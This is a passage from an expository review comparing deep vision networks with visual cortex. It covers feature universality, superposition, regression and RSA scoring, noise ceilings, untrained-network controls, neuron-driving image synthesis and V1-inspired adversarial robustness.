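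Olah and colleagues also suggested extending the test to brains. If biologists found a feature in a brain after it had first been discovered in artificial networks, this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

### A partial match in the mouse

Ding and colleagues' results in mouse V1 come close to fulfilling this prediction. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons and trained a convolutional network to predict them. They used the network to make the image that should excite a given neuron most, then 20 more that were as different from one another as possible but should still evoke at least 85 per cent of the maximum response. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons. Across 500 neurons, the varied images evoked an average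 of 75 per cent of the response to the best image.

Many of the neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part needed a particular pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. To test this, Ding and colleagues made new images with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of texture in the other. In live mice, these images evoked 86 per cent of the response to the original varied images. Images with texture in both parts evoked 31 per cent.

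In about three quarters of neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. To test whether such neurons detect boundaries between fine and coarse regions, the researchers took photographs of birds and replaced each bird and its background with different gratings. According to the model, 99.1 per cent of neurons responded best to a crop containing a boundary. The two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2 per cent of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6 per cent, and in both for 38.3 per cent. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

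Ding and colleagues write that this organisation "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The parallel is more convincing because their method did not target such cells. But in live mice, they confirmed only the two-part receptive field. The evidence for a preference for boundaries between different frequencies comes from the model, and they did not show the bird-shaped gratings to the animals.

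The neurons also differ from the network's units in how specific a pattern they need. A high-low frequency detector responds to many patterns on its coarse side, because the units that feed it are not very selective for orientation. The mouse neurons need a specific pattern in the fixed part, and replacing it with random pieces of photographs reduced their response to 55 per cent. The prediction has therefore come partly true for mice, and Ding and colleagues say it would be important to look for the same organisation in primates.

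### Blur, from the macaque to AlexNet

Researchers have also started with a property of the brain and looked for it in a network. In *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4*, Oleskiw, Nowack and Pasupathy (2018) recorded from 65 V4 neurons while showing macaques simple shapes with different amounts of blur. The responses of 42 neurons declined as blur increased, as expected, because blur weakens edges, but 11 neurons responded most strongly to an intermediate amount.

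Blurring a shape also makes it larger and fainter, so these neurons' responses to blur might have reflected a preference for a certain size or contrast. Oleskiw and colleagues tested 26 neurons with shapes 10 per cent larger or smaller, and the effect of blur stayed much the same. They also tested 34 neurons with sharp shapes that were as faint as the blurred ones, and 31 of them responded differently to faintness and to blur.

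In their 2019 preprint *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair showed AlexNet the same kind of shapes. They used 2,534 images of 51 shapes, at up to eight angles and seven levels of blur. Under their strict criterion, a unit was blur-selective if its average response at an intermediate level of blur exceeded its response to every sharp shape and every fully blurred one. This criterion was met by 2.7 per cent of units in the second layer, 11 per cent in the third and 9 per cent in the fourth. They consider the proportion of blur-selective units roughly similar to that in V4, but the comparison can't be exact because a looser criterion raised the second layer's share to 11 per cent.

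The network let Entezari and Bair search millions of pieces of photographs for the ones that blur-selective units prefer, which is almost impossible to do in a monkey. Some units preferred out-of-focus backgrounds, some preferred soft shading on rounded surfaces, and others responded to a boundary between a sharp region and a blurred one. After looking at the preferred images of all 256 second-layer units, they judged 36 to be mainly of this boundary type. The test with shapes had missed most of these 36, because blurring a whole shape excites one side of such a unit and suppresses the other.

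These boundary units sound very much like high-low frequency detectors, which the OpenAI group also found in AlexNet's second layer. If they are the same, two groups found the same feature using different methods. Entezari and Bair predicted that the cortex, and V4 in particular, might contain similar cells. The macaque recordings can't confirm this because every shape the animals saw was blurred evenly around its whole edge. The classification of AlexNet's units was also subjective and covered only one trained copy of the network.

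### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that it isn't detecting a property they share. Such polysemantic units make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them may stand for 25 different relationships.

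Olah and colleagues describe a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent unit and spreads the car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

An invented example with three units shows how this can work. Each unit detects one breed of dog, and a car excites all three weakly. The next layer calculates two outputs, max(0, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2) for cars and max(0, u₁ − u₂ − u₃) for dog A:

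```
                  u₁  u₂  u₃     car   dog A

dog A              2   0   0      0      2
dog B              0   2   0      0      0
car                1   1   1      1      0
dogs A and B       2   2   0      2      0
```

The three units represent four things correctly as long as only one is present. When two breeds appear together, the network wrongly detects a car and misses dog A. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, such as things that might fill the same small part of a photograph.

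A search for universal features can miss a feature that a combination of units detects but no single unit does. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders, which apply the principle of sparse coding to a layer's responses. Gorton found additional curve features that fill gaps in the range of angles that InceptionV1's curve detectors cover. The result is encouraging because the autoencoders were not told to look for curves or missing angles.

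A feature may span more than one layer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, which searching one layer at a time could miss.

### Shared dimensions in 162 networks

Comparing combinations of units across many networks is difficult, because each network has its own units in its own order. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, avoided this by comparing how networks group images. They showed 162 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated how similar its second-to-last layer's responses were for every pair of photographs. They then approximated this table of similarities with 50 dimensions:

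S(i, j) ≈ Σ W(i, k) W(j, k)

where S(i, j) is the similarity of photographs i and j, and W(i, k) is how strongly photograph i belongs to dimension k. None of the W values can be negative. Two photographs are therefore similar if they belong strongly to the same dimensions, one of which might group animals and another things of the same colour.

Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of every pair of networks one to one and measured how well the matched dimensions agreed. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement across all the other networks, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Even repeated analyses of a single network reached a median agreement of only 0.84, so the highest scores were about 64 per cent of the practical maximum. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the recurring dimensions come from training rather than from architecture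 alone.

The researchers asked raters to look at the 64 photographs that belonged most strongly to a dimension and say what, if anything, they had in common. The raters found no clear theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. About 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by the kind of thing they showed. These results support the idea that meaningful features are the ones that recur.

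However, dimensions found in only one network contributed as much to that network's table of similarities as universal ones did. A large part of what each network represents is therefore neither widely shared nor easy to name. This is a problem for the strongest version of universality, in which a single catalogue of features would work for every network.

The study doesn't establish whether the networks use the same circuits, since two networks could group photographs in the same way but calculate the groups differently. Groups based on kinds of object are also more likely to appear in the second-to-last layer, because the network is about to produce its answer. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, the more universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them concerned kinds of object.

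No single difference in architecture, training task, training images, size or accuracy explained why some dimensions were universal. A cause common to all the networks, such as the kinds of photograph people take, could still be responsible. Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted the activity of neurons in macaque IT and people's judgements of which objects are alike.

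## Predicting recorded brain responses

Mahner and colleagues used predictions of neural responses in macaque IT as one check on their universal dimensions. Since 2014, such predictions have been the main evidence that networks resemble the brain beyond the first layer. Researchers usually compare networks with the brain using either regression, which fits weights to predict a neuron's responses from the network's, or representational similarity analysis (RSA), which fits no weights.

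### Regression

Experimenters show a set of images to an animal or a person and record how strongly each neuron responds to each one. They pass the same images through a network and take the responses of one layer, often thousands of numbers per image. Then they try to express each neuron's response as a weighted sum of these numbers:

ŷᵢ = b + Σ βₖ xᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted response to image i, xᵢₖ is the layer's k-th output for that image, βₖ is the weight on that output, and b is a constant.

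If there are more numbers than images, a weighted sum can reproduce the recorded responses exactly, even when the numbers are random noise. A close fit to those images therefore proves nothing. Ridge regression, a common remedy, discourages large weights by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α Σ βₖ²

where yᵢ is the recorded response and α sets the strength of the penalty. The real test uses images that played no part in the fitting. Researchers predict the responses to these held-out images and correlate the predictions with the recordings. The median correlation over all the neurons is a common measure of neural predictivity.

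In *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (2026), for example, Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli used the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the images, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every image had been used for testing. Instead of ridge regression, they used partial least squares, which first reduces the layer's responses to 25 combinations that vary with the neuron's responses. They did this for every layer of a network and reported the highest score.

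Regression also works for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel contains so many neurons that its response can hide the tuning of individual cells.

### Representational similarity analysis

In RSA, the responses of all the voxels or neurons in an area to one image form a pattern. The dissimilarity of two images is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their patterns. It is 0 for patterns of the same shape, 1 for unrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. Calculating this for every pair of images gives one table for the brain area and another for a layer of the network. The score is the correlation between the two tables. Here is an invented case with three photographs:

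```
                     brain   network
dog A and dog B       0.2      0.1
dog A and car         0.9      0.6
dog B and car         0.7      0.5
```

The numbers differ, but the pairs fall in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. Real tables are much longer. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used 720 photographs, which make 258,840 pairs.

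RSA is less flexible than regression because it has no weights to fit. However, every unit in the network affects the score, including those that resemble nothing in the brain. A network could therefore contain all the features of V1 and still score badly because it also contains many others.

### Noise ceilings

Neurons respond a little differently each time an image appears, and fMRI adds more noise. Because of this noise, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach with the data. For regression, they can split the repeated presentations into two halves and correlate a neuron's average responses in one half with those in the other. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the overall average is about 2r/(1 + r). With r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67, and a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the recorded averages at √0.67 = 0.82. A score of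 0.6 would then be 73 per cent of the maximum.

For RSA, the ceiling usually comes from the agreement between people. Its lower bound is the average correlation between one person's table and the combined table of the others. Leutenegger's lower bound for V1 was only 0.051, because he had data from three people, who saw each photograph once. The upper bound compares each person with an average that includes that person. His was 0.572, but shuffling the image labels still gave 0.548, so nearly all of it came from comparing people with themselves.

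A model can reach such a low bound without being a good model of V1. Leutenegger obtained an RSA score of 0.054 by representing each photograph only by its overall brightness.

### Matching layers to areas

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) optimised a network to categorise objects, not to match neurons. They used regression to test how well its layers predicted recordings from V4 and IT in macaques. The top layer still predicted IT well, and the intermediate layers predicted V4.

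Güçlü and van Gerven (2015) reported a similar order in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, this time from human fMRI. The lower layers of their network corresponded to V1, V2 and V3, and the deeper layers to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, as Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*

These results were much stronger evidence than a visual likeness between filters and cells, because the networks had to predict responses to particular images. The results made it reasonable to think of a trained network as a rough model of the whole ventral stream. The match between the order of the layers and the order of the visual areas is weaker evidence than the predictions, because receptive fields that grow from layer to layer could produce some of that match.

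The pattern is less orderly in electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Baghel and colleagues predicted the EEG of ten people from every layer of six convolutional networks and two vision transformers. The convolutional networks matched the recordings best at their earliest layers and worse at deeper ones. One of them, CORnet-S, has stages that its designers named V1, V2, V4 and IT, yet its IT stage matched the recordings as poorly as the deepest layers of the others. The transformers still matched the recordings well at much deeper layers.

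The EEG result doesn't refute the earlier studies, because Baghel and colleagues recorded mostly occipital signals from 17 electrodes at the back of the head, which were unlikely to reveal a layer's resemblance to IT. It does suggest that the match between depth and cortical area depends on how researchers measure the brain and which networks they choose.

### Hand-built and learned models of V1

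The first-layer filters of convolutional networks closely resemble V1 cells, so V1 should be the easiest area for the networks to predict. In *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) tested this with recordings from awake monkeys. Features from VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects, predicted the responses better than a bank of Gabor filters and about as well as a network trained directly on the recordings.

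The researchers concluded that a good model of V1 needs several nonlinear steps between the pixels and the response. If they are right, V1 corresponds best to a layer some way into the network, even though the first layer's filters look most like the receptive fields of simple cells.

Yerxa and colleagues found the opposite order. Their hand-built model predicted the responses of the 102 V1 neurons substantially better than any of the learned networks. The model was a steerable pyramid, a fixed set of filters at four orientations and five scales, with outputs like those of simple and complex cells. AlexNet trained on object labels did only modestly better than AlexNet with random weights.

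Adversarial training led to better predictions of V1 responses than ordinary training on labels. So did Yerxa and colleagues' method, in which each stage of the network learns separately, without labels, from short artificial videos.

The choice of images may explain part of the disagreement. Cadena and colleagues used natural images, whereas Yerxa and colleagues' recordings come from earlier experiments with two kinds of synthetic image. One imitates natural textures such as tree bark. The other is noise that matches the textures' contrast at each frequency and orientation but has scrambled phases, so it has no edges. A V1 cell's response to such noise should depend mainly on how much contrast lies near the cell's preferred orientation and frequency, which a steerable pyramid measures.

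Scrambled phases can't be the whole explanation, though. When Yerxa and colleagues scored textures and noise separately, the models predicted V1 responses no better for the textures. But even the textures lack the objects and outlines of ordinary photographs, where extra nonlinear steps might help more.

The models also differed. VGG-19 has smaller, more closely spaced filters than AlexNet and more layers in which to build up a V1-like response. Yerxa and colleagues resized the images to 112 pixels across for the networks but not for the pyramid, so the pyramid may have received finer detail. Testing VGG-19 and the steerable pyramid on both sets of recordings would help separate these explanations.

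A broader comparison suggests that learning to recognise objects does little to help a network predict V1 responses. Parthasarathy and colleagues took the scores of many networks from Brain-Score, a public platform that tests models against neural recordings and behaviour. More accurate networks matched human recognition better (correlation 0.57) and, less strongly, neurons in IT. But accuracy had no relation, or a slightly negative one, to how well a network predicted V1 and V2. The V1 and V2 scores came from the same recordings of responses to textures and noise that Yerxa and colleagues used, so this result isn't independent support for theirs.

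### Untrained networks as a control

If an untrained network predicts a brain area as well as a trained one, the architecture alone may explain the score. Yerxa and colleagues investigated how the untrained AlexNet came so close to the trained one. For each neuron, they limited the regression to between 5 and 1,000 of the network's responses, chosen with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In V1, the untrained network approached the label-trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of responses. Regression can evidently combine many random filters into something like a V1 cell, much as later layers can learn to use a frozen random first layer. The trained network had more of the useful information in a few units, a difference that barely showed in the ordinary score.

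Leutenegger cites two other studies as evidence that untrained networks can rival or even beat trained ones: a conference paper by Truzzi and Cusack (2020) on convolutional networks with random weights, and *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* by Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025).

His own study seemed to add an example. He trained copies of a small network with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using backpropagation or one of three other learning rules, and left other copies untrained. He then used RSA to compare the first layer of each with V1 in the three people who had seen the 720 photographs. The untrained network scored 0.053, and the one trained by backpropagation scored 0.022.

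There were already reasons to treat the difference with caution. The networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide but were tested on images 224 pixels wide, and shrinking the test images to 32 pixels removed the difference. In the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, the network trained by backpropagation scored slightly higher (0.008 against −0.003).

### How a normalisation choice created the advantage

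In a reanalysis later in 2026, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger traced the result to how he had prepared the fMRI data. Both papers are preprints by one independent researcher, who relied on a language model to write and run much of the code and to draft most of the second paper, so the explanation still needs an outside check.

Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every image. Researchers normally remove these differences by subtracting each voxel's average response and dividing by its spread. Leutenegger had calculated the averages over all 9,840 trials from 12 sessions. But all 720 photographs came from a single session, and that session's averages differed from the overall ones, so the same leftover profile remained in every pattern.

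A hypothetical example with three voxels shows how such a profile changes the dissimilarities. Images A and B produce opposite patterns, and the profile is a strong response in the third voxel.

```
                            image A       image B     dissimilarity

no profile                 1  -1   0     -1   1   0       2.00
profile in both            1  -1   6     -1   1   6       0.15
half as strong in A        1  -1   3     -1   1   6       0.31
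```

With the shared profile present, the opposite patterns look almost identical. The dissimilarity then depends largely on how strongly each image drives that profile, not on how the images' own patterns differ.

Leutenegger tested this explanation on the original data (THINGS) and on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains fMRI from eight people. He recorded his prediction about the unnormalised NSD data before downloading them. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score at V1 minus the trained network's, using single presentations.

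| Normalisation of voxels | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

The second row differs between the data sets because the NSD images were spread over 30 sessions, so subtracting the overall averages left no common profile. Without any normalisation, the untrained network was ahead in all eight people, as he had predicted.

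He also examined why the profile favours random weights. With the profile present, the brain's table of dissimilarities mostly reflected how strongly each image drove V1 overall. The untrained network's table had more of this kind of structure than the trained network's (correlation 0.56 versus 0.21 in NSD). It resembled the brain's table because overall strength dominated both, even though the untrained network was no better at predicting which images produced strong responses. Removing this structure from both the brain and network tables changed the NSD difference from +0.116 to −0.009.

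This is a convincing account of the NSD result but doesn't explain everything in THINGS. The untrained network still led there by 0.021 after the same correction to the unnormalised data. It also led by 0.023 when Leutenegger measured dissimilarity as the straight-line distance between patterns, a measure that a common profile cannot affect.

To see how much such choices matter, he ran 28 versions of the analysis. In THINGS, five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In NSD, normalised within sessions, none favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one. He reports that 24 of the 88 predictions he had fixed in advance failed, including some about the cause. Reporting these failures makes the paper easier to trust, but they also show how much of the explanation he worked out during the study.

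Leutenegger's explanation can't account for the untrained AlexNet's good regression score in Yerxa and colleagues' study, because the constant b in the regression absorbs any constant difference between voxels. Leutenegger also didn't reanalyse the data behind the earlier reports.

### Brightness and contrast as a baseline

In Leutenegger's regression, the trained network predicted responses better than the untrained one in both data sets, and did so for every person in NSD. But a baseline with only two maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast, predicted V1 better than either network. The table gives the median correlations with reliable voxels when he reduced each map to a 4 by 4 grid.

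| Predictor | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network, first layer | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network, first layer | 0.043 | 0.342 |

A baseline using only brightness and contrast reaches a correlation of 0.417 with V1, compared with 0.395 for the network. The baseline describes each image with 32 numbers, while the network uses 512. The networks in this regression were all copies of the same small architecture, so a larger network trained on ImageNet might have beaten the baseline.

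In the THINGS data, a bank of Gabor filters did much worse than brightness and contrast, with scores between −0.006 and 0.021. This is almost the reverse of Yerxa and colleagues' result, in which oriented filters were the best model of V1. The type of recording probably matters. A single neuron has a preferred orientation, but a voxel averages over cells with many preferences, which leaves mainly the amount of contrast. The Gabor bank's low scores are still surprising, because its responses also strengthen with contrast.

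fMRI of V1 is therefore a poor way to test whether a network's oriented filters match the cortex. A network can predict much of a voxel's response without any orientation selectivity, while single-neuron recordings at least contain the property in question.

### What a high score leaves undetermined

Even a network with a high score on good recordings may carry the information in a different form from the brain. In one network, a single unit might behave just like a recorded neuron. In another, the same prediction might require a weighted sum of thousands of units. Suppose that one system has a unit for faces and a unit for houses, while another has two units that each respond to a mixture:

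```
             face unit   house unit      mixed 1   mixed 2

face             1           0            0.71      0.71
house            0           1            0.71     -0.71
neither          0           0            0         0
```

The second pair is a rotation of the first. Regression can recover the face unit exactly by adding the two mixed units and multiplying by 0.71. The straight-line distances between the three images are the same in both systems, so RSA based on those distances gives the same result for both, even though only the first system has units that anyone would call face and house detectors.

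In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) designed a comparison sensitive to this difference. They used fMRI data from four people in NSD and divided the higher visual cortex into three streams: the ventral stream, a lateral stream associated with motion and social information, and a dorsal stream associated with guiding actions. They approximated each stream's responses with 20 components, allowing only positive responses and positive voxel weights. The consistent components in the ventral stream included ones for faces, places, bodies, food and text.

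Next, for every pair of images, they recorded whether the same component responded most strongly to both. Because the algorithm involves chance, they repeated the procedure 50 times and averaged the results into a table. The score is the correlation between this table and one calculated the same way from a network. Here are the three kinds of score for trained AlexNet. Only numbers within the same column are comparable.

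| Stream | Regression | RSA | Sparse components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventral | 0.180 | 0.347 | 0.187 |
| Lateral | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.047 |
| Dorsal | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.058 |

When fit is measured by regression, a network trained to name objects fits the dorsal stream best, which makes little sense if a good fit means a shared function. The untrained AlexNet scored about half as high in every stream. When sparse components are compared instead, the ventral stream scores clearly highest, and the scores for the other two streams fall close to those of an untrained network.

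Marvi and colleagues conclude that networks and the ventral stream have similar axes of tuning, which goes further than their results allow. When they matched brain and network components one to one, a more direct test of shared tuning, the similarity was modest in all three streams. The brain components also come from voxels, so they can't show how individual neurons are tuned. The result is better evidence that regression misses real differences between the streams than that the network's units correspond to neurons.

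Another problem is that very different networks can have nearly the same score. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 models with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained on photographs or videos, with and without labels. For most areas of the visual cortex, several dissimilar models scored too close to the best one to be distinguished from it. With regression, the leading models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's fMRI did. This doesn't mean the models were more brain-like than a real brain, because fMRI contains measurement noise and a network's responses don't.

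Höfling and colleagues therefore added a requirement involving several areas at once. They compared V1 in one person with each of 19 visual areas in another, which gave a profile of 19 scores. V1 resembled some areas more than others, and the profile was highly consistent from person to person. They then took the layer that best matched V1, compared it with the same 19 areas, and correlated its profile with V1's. They did the same for the other areas.

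A good model of V1 should resemble V1 more than it resembles areas that do something else. Suppose that V1 in one brain scores 0.9 with V1 in another brain, 0.7 with that brain's V2 and 0.3 with an area further along. A network layer that scores 0.9 with all three would do very well in a test of V1 alone, but it isn't specifically like V1, because it matches the other two areas equally well.

No model's profile matched the brain's as closely as different brains' profiles matched each other. Models with almost the same score for an area often had quite different profiles. The V-JEPA 2 family, trained on videos without labels, had the highest overall scores but matched the profiles of most areas poorly. For most areas, requiring both a high score and a closely matching profile ruled out most candidates.

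Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Blood flow and averaging within voxels affect every brain scan but not a network's responses, so some of the consistency between people might not reflect how they process images. As a partial check, Höfling and colleagues compared the profiles with maps of the brain's physical connections from 1,065 other people. The profiles and maps agreed better than chance for V1, V2, V3 and three other areas, but not for the remaining 13. The profiles are therefore best supported in the early visual cortex, where they have at least some basis in anatomy.

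## Interventions and behaviour

A regression can predict a neuron's responses to new photographs while relying on the wrong features, because many features occur together in photographs. Experiments that alter the images or the network are harder to pass by accident. Researchers can use a network to design an artificial image and check whether a real neuron responds to it as predicted. They can also replace part of a network with a model of V1 and see how its behaviour changes, or test networks and people on images that separate features that usually occur together.

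### Images designed to drive neurons

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, designed images to drive chosen recording sites in macaque V4. At each site, an electrode picks up spikes from one or a few neurons. They took a network trained to recognise objects and fitted a mapping from its responses to those of each site. They then applied activation maximisation to the network and mapping together to find the image predicted to drive a chosen site most strongly. When the monkeys saw these images, activity at the targeted sites rose above naturally occurring levels.

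Bashivan and colleagues also tried to control many sites at once. This is harder because an image that excites one site usually excites others with similar preferences. They report more independent control than any earlier method achieved, though they call their method "not yet perfect".

This is better evidence than a high regression score. A search for the best image often finds one that works only because of quirks in the network, and such an image should have no special effect on a monkey's neurons. The success in V4 suggests that the network and the cortex are sensitive to some of the same patterns. But the mapping combined many units to model each site, so the result doesn't show that any one unit matches a neuron, or that V4 produces its responses by the same steps as the network.

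Walker, Sinz and Tolias introduced the procedure that Ding and colleagues later used in mouse V1 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019). They recorded the responses of more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice to 5,000 photographs. Their predictive network had three convolutional layers and also accounted for eye position, pupil size and running. It reached 77.8 per cent of the performance that the noise in the recordings allowed. For each of 150 neurons per mouse, they then searched for the image with the highest predicted response and tested it on the same neuron over the following days.

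The images had sharp corners, checkerboards, dotted textures and curved strokes, and looked very different from Gabor functions. Starting the search from different noise produced much the same image. To find out whether the extra detail mattered, Walker and colleagues compared each designed image with the neuron's linear receptive field (the best single filter for predicting its responses), the Gabor function with the highest response predicted by the network, and two images from a new set of 5,000 photographs.

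| Rival image | Neurons | Designed image stronger | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor function | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to the same area | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The Gabor result is evidence against the standard models of both simple and complex cells. At a fixed contrast, the best image for the complex-cell model is a weighted sum of its two Gabor functions, which is another Gabor function with its stripes shifted. If these mouse neurons followed either model, no corner or checkerboard could have driven them more strongly than the best Gabor function.

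Some of the linear receptive fields nevertheless looked like Gabor functions, and they predicted ordinary responses better than the designed images did when Walker and colleagues used both as filters. An invented neuron shows how both results can hold:

r = u(1 + v)

Suppose a neuron's response to an image is u + uv, where u measures how well the image matches a Gabor function and v measures how well it matches an extra detail, such as a corner. Suppose also that in photographs u and v are independent, and each is as often positive as negative. The effect of v then averages out, and a linear map of the neuron shows only the Gabor function. But if the total contrast is fixed so that u² + v² = 1, the image that produces the strongest response has u = 0.87 and v = 0.5. Its response is 1.30, compared with 1 for the Gabor function alone. A Gabor function can therefore be a fair summary of a cell's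 ordinary behaviour even when a different image excites the cell most.

The corners and checkerboards may be specific to mice. Mice see much less sharply than macaques, and Walker and colleagues suggest that a small animal might benefit from extracting complicated features early because its brain is smaller. They also selected neurons with reliable, reasonably predictable responses, so their figures describe only that part of the population.

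The network in the mouse experiment was trained on neural recordings, not object recognition. Its success therefore shows that a few convolutional layers can describe what V1 cells do, but not that learning to recognise objects leads to the same features. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, networks fitted to recordings have begun to surpass networks trained on tasks as models of neural activity. However, fitted networks trained on natural videos are poor at predicting responses to artificial stimuli such as gratings, so Walker and colleagues had to test their predictions in the animals.

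### Adversarial examples

Monkey neurons responded to images designed with the help of a network, but some images that look ordinary to people cause a network to give completely wrong answers. An adversarial example is a photograph with a small added pattern, calculated to change the network's answer. Calculating the pattern requires the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel. An attack that uses full knowledge of the weights is called a white-box attack.

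Simple arithmetic shows why tiny changes can have large effects. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Take a unit with one weight for each value, every weight being either 0.01 or −0.01, and let brightness run from 0 to 1. Now raise each value by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, where the weight is positive, and lower it by the same amount where the weight is negative:

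- change with calculated signs: 0.01 × 150,528 / 255 ≈ 5.9
- typical change with random signs: 0.01 × √150,528 / 255 ≈ 0.015

The calculated pattern has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one of equal strength, because none of its contributions cancel. For very small changes to an image, a deep network behaves approximately like a single weighted sum.

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, found that networks that explained V1 responses better also stayed more accurate under adversarial attack (correlation 0.85). They measured how much of the variation in the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons each of 30 networks could explain, then attacked the networks by adding very weak patterns to images. Some patterns changed no pixel by more than a quarter of one brightness step. The correlation was still 0.73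 without the three networks that had received adversarial training.

### Replacing the first layers with a model of V1

To test whether resembling V1 makes a network robust, which a correlation can't show, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet, the hybrid that Parthasarathy and colleagues later included in their comparisons. They replaced the first block of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1 and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual. The standard version has 256 simple and 256 complex channels at each position, all built from Gabor functions based on macaque data.

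Dapello and colleagues also made the V1 stage noisy. A real V1 neuron gives a different number of spikes each time it sees the same image, and the variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean. They scaled the responses to match spike counts in a 25-millisecond window, where the average response to an image is 0.324 spikes, and added random noise with variance equal to the response. For an average response, the standard deviation of the noise is √0.324 = 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response.

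The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images that four versions of ResNet-50 labelled correctly. "Corrupted" images had ordinary defects such as blur, noise or fog.

| Network | Under attack | Corrupted | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| Training with noise and altered textures | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| Built-in V1 stage | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

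The V1 stage tripled accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about four points, a much smaller loss than adversarial training causes. Networks based on AlexNet and CORnet-S also became more robust. Accuracy on corrupted images improved only slightly, and stronger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. This table gives the change in percentage points compared with the complete V1 stage.

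| Change | Under attack | Corrupted | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor parameters drawn evenly, not as in macaques | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No high spatial frequencies | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No low spatial frequencies | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Noise was by far the most important part of the V1 stage. Without it, the stage would raise accuracy under attack by only about four points over the ordinary network. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the gain across attacks and corruptions was less than half that of the complete V1 stage, so the fixed filters and the noise evidently work better together.

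Noise makes a network's responses vary, which could make the network harder to attack. To account for this, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradient estimates at each step of an attack. When they kept the noise in training but switched it off during the attack, more than half of the gain remained. Training with noise had therefore changed the later layers, presumably by teaching them not to depend on differences too small to stand out from the noise.

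The first row of the table matters most for the resemblance between filters and V1 cells. Gabor functions with evenly spread parameters protected the network about as well as those with the macaque's own mixture of frequencies, shapes and sizes. Closely matching the macaque distributions, which Ringach's measurements make it possible to test, therefore added almost nothing to robustness. The noisy and noiseless versions also explained V1 responses about equally well but differed greatly in robustness. So a network's score at predicting V1 can't be what makes it robust, even though the two were strongly correlated across the 30 networks.

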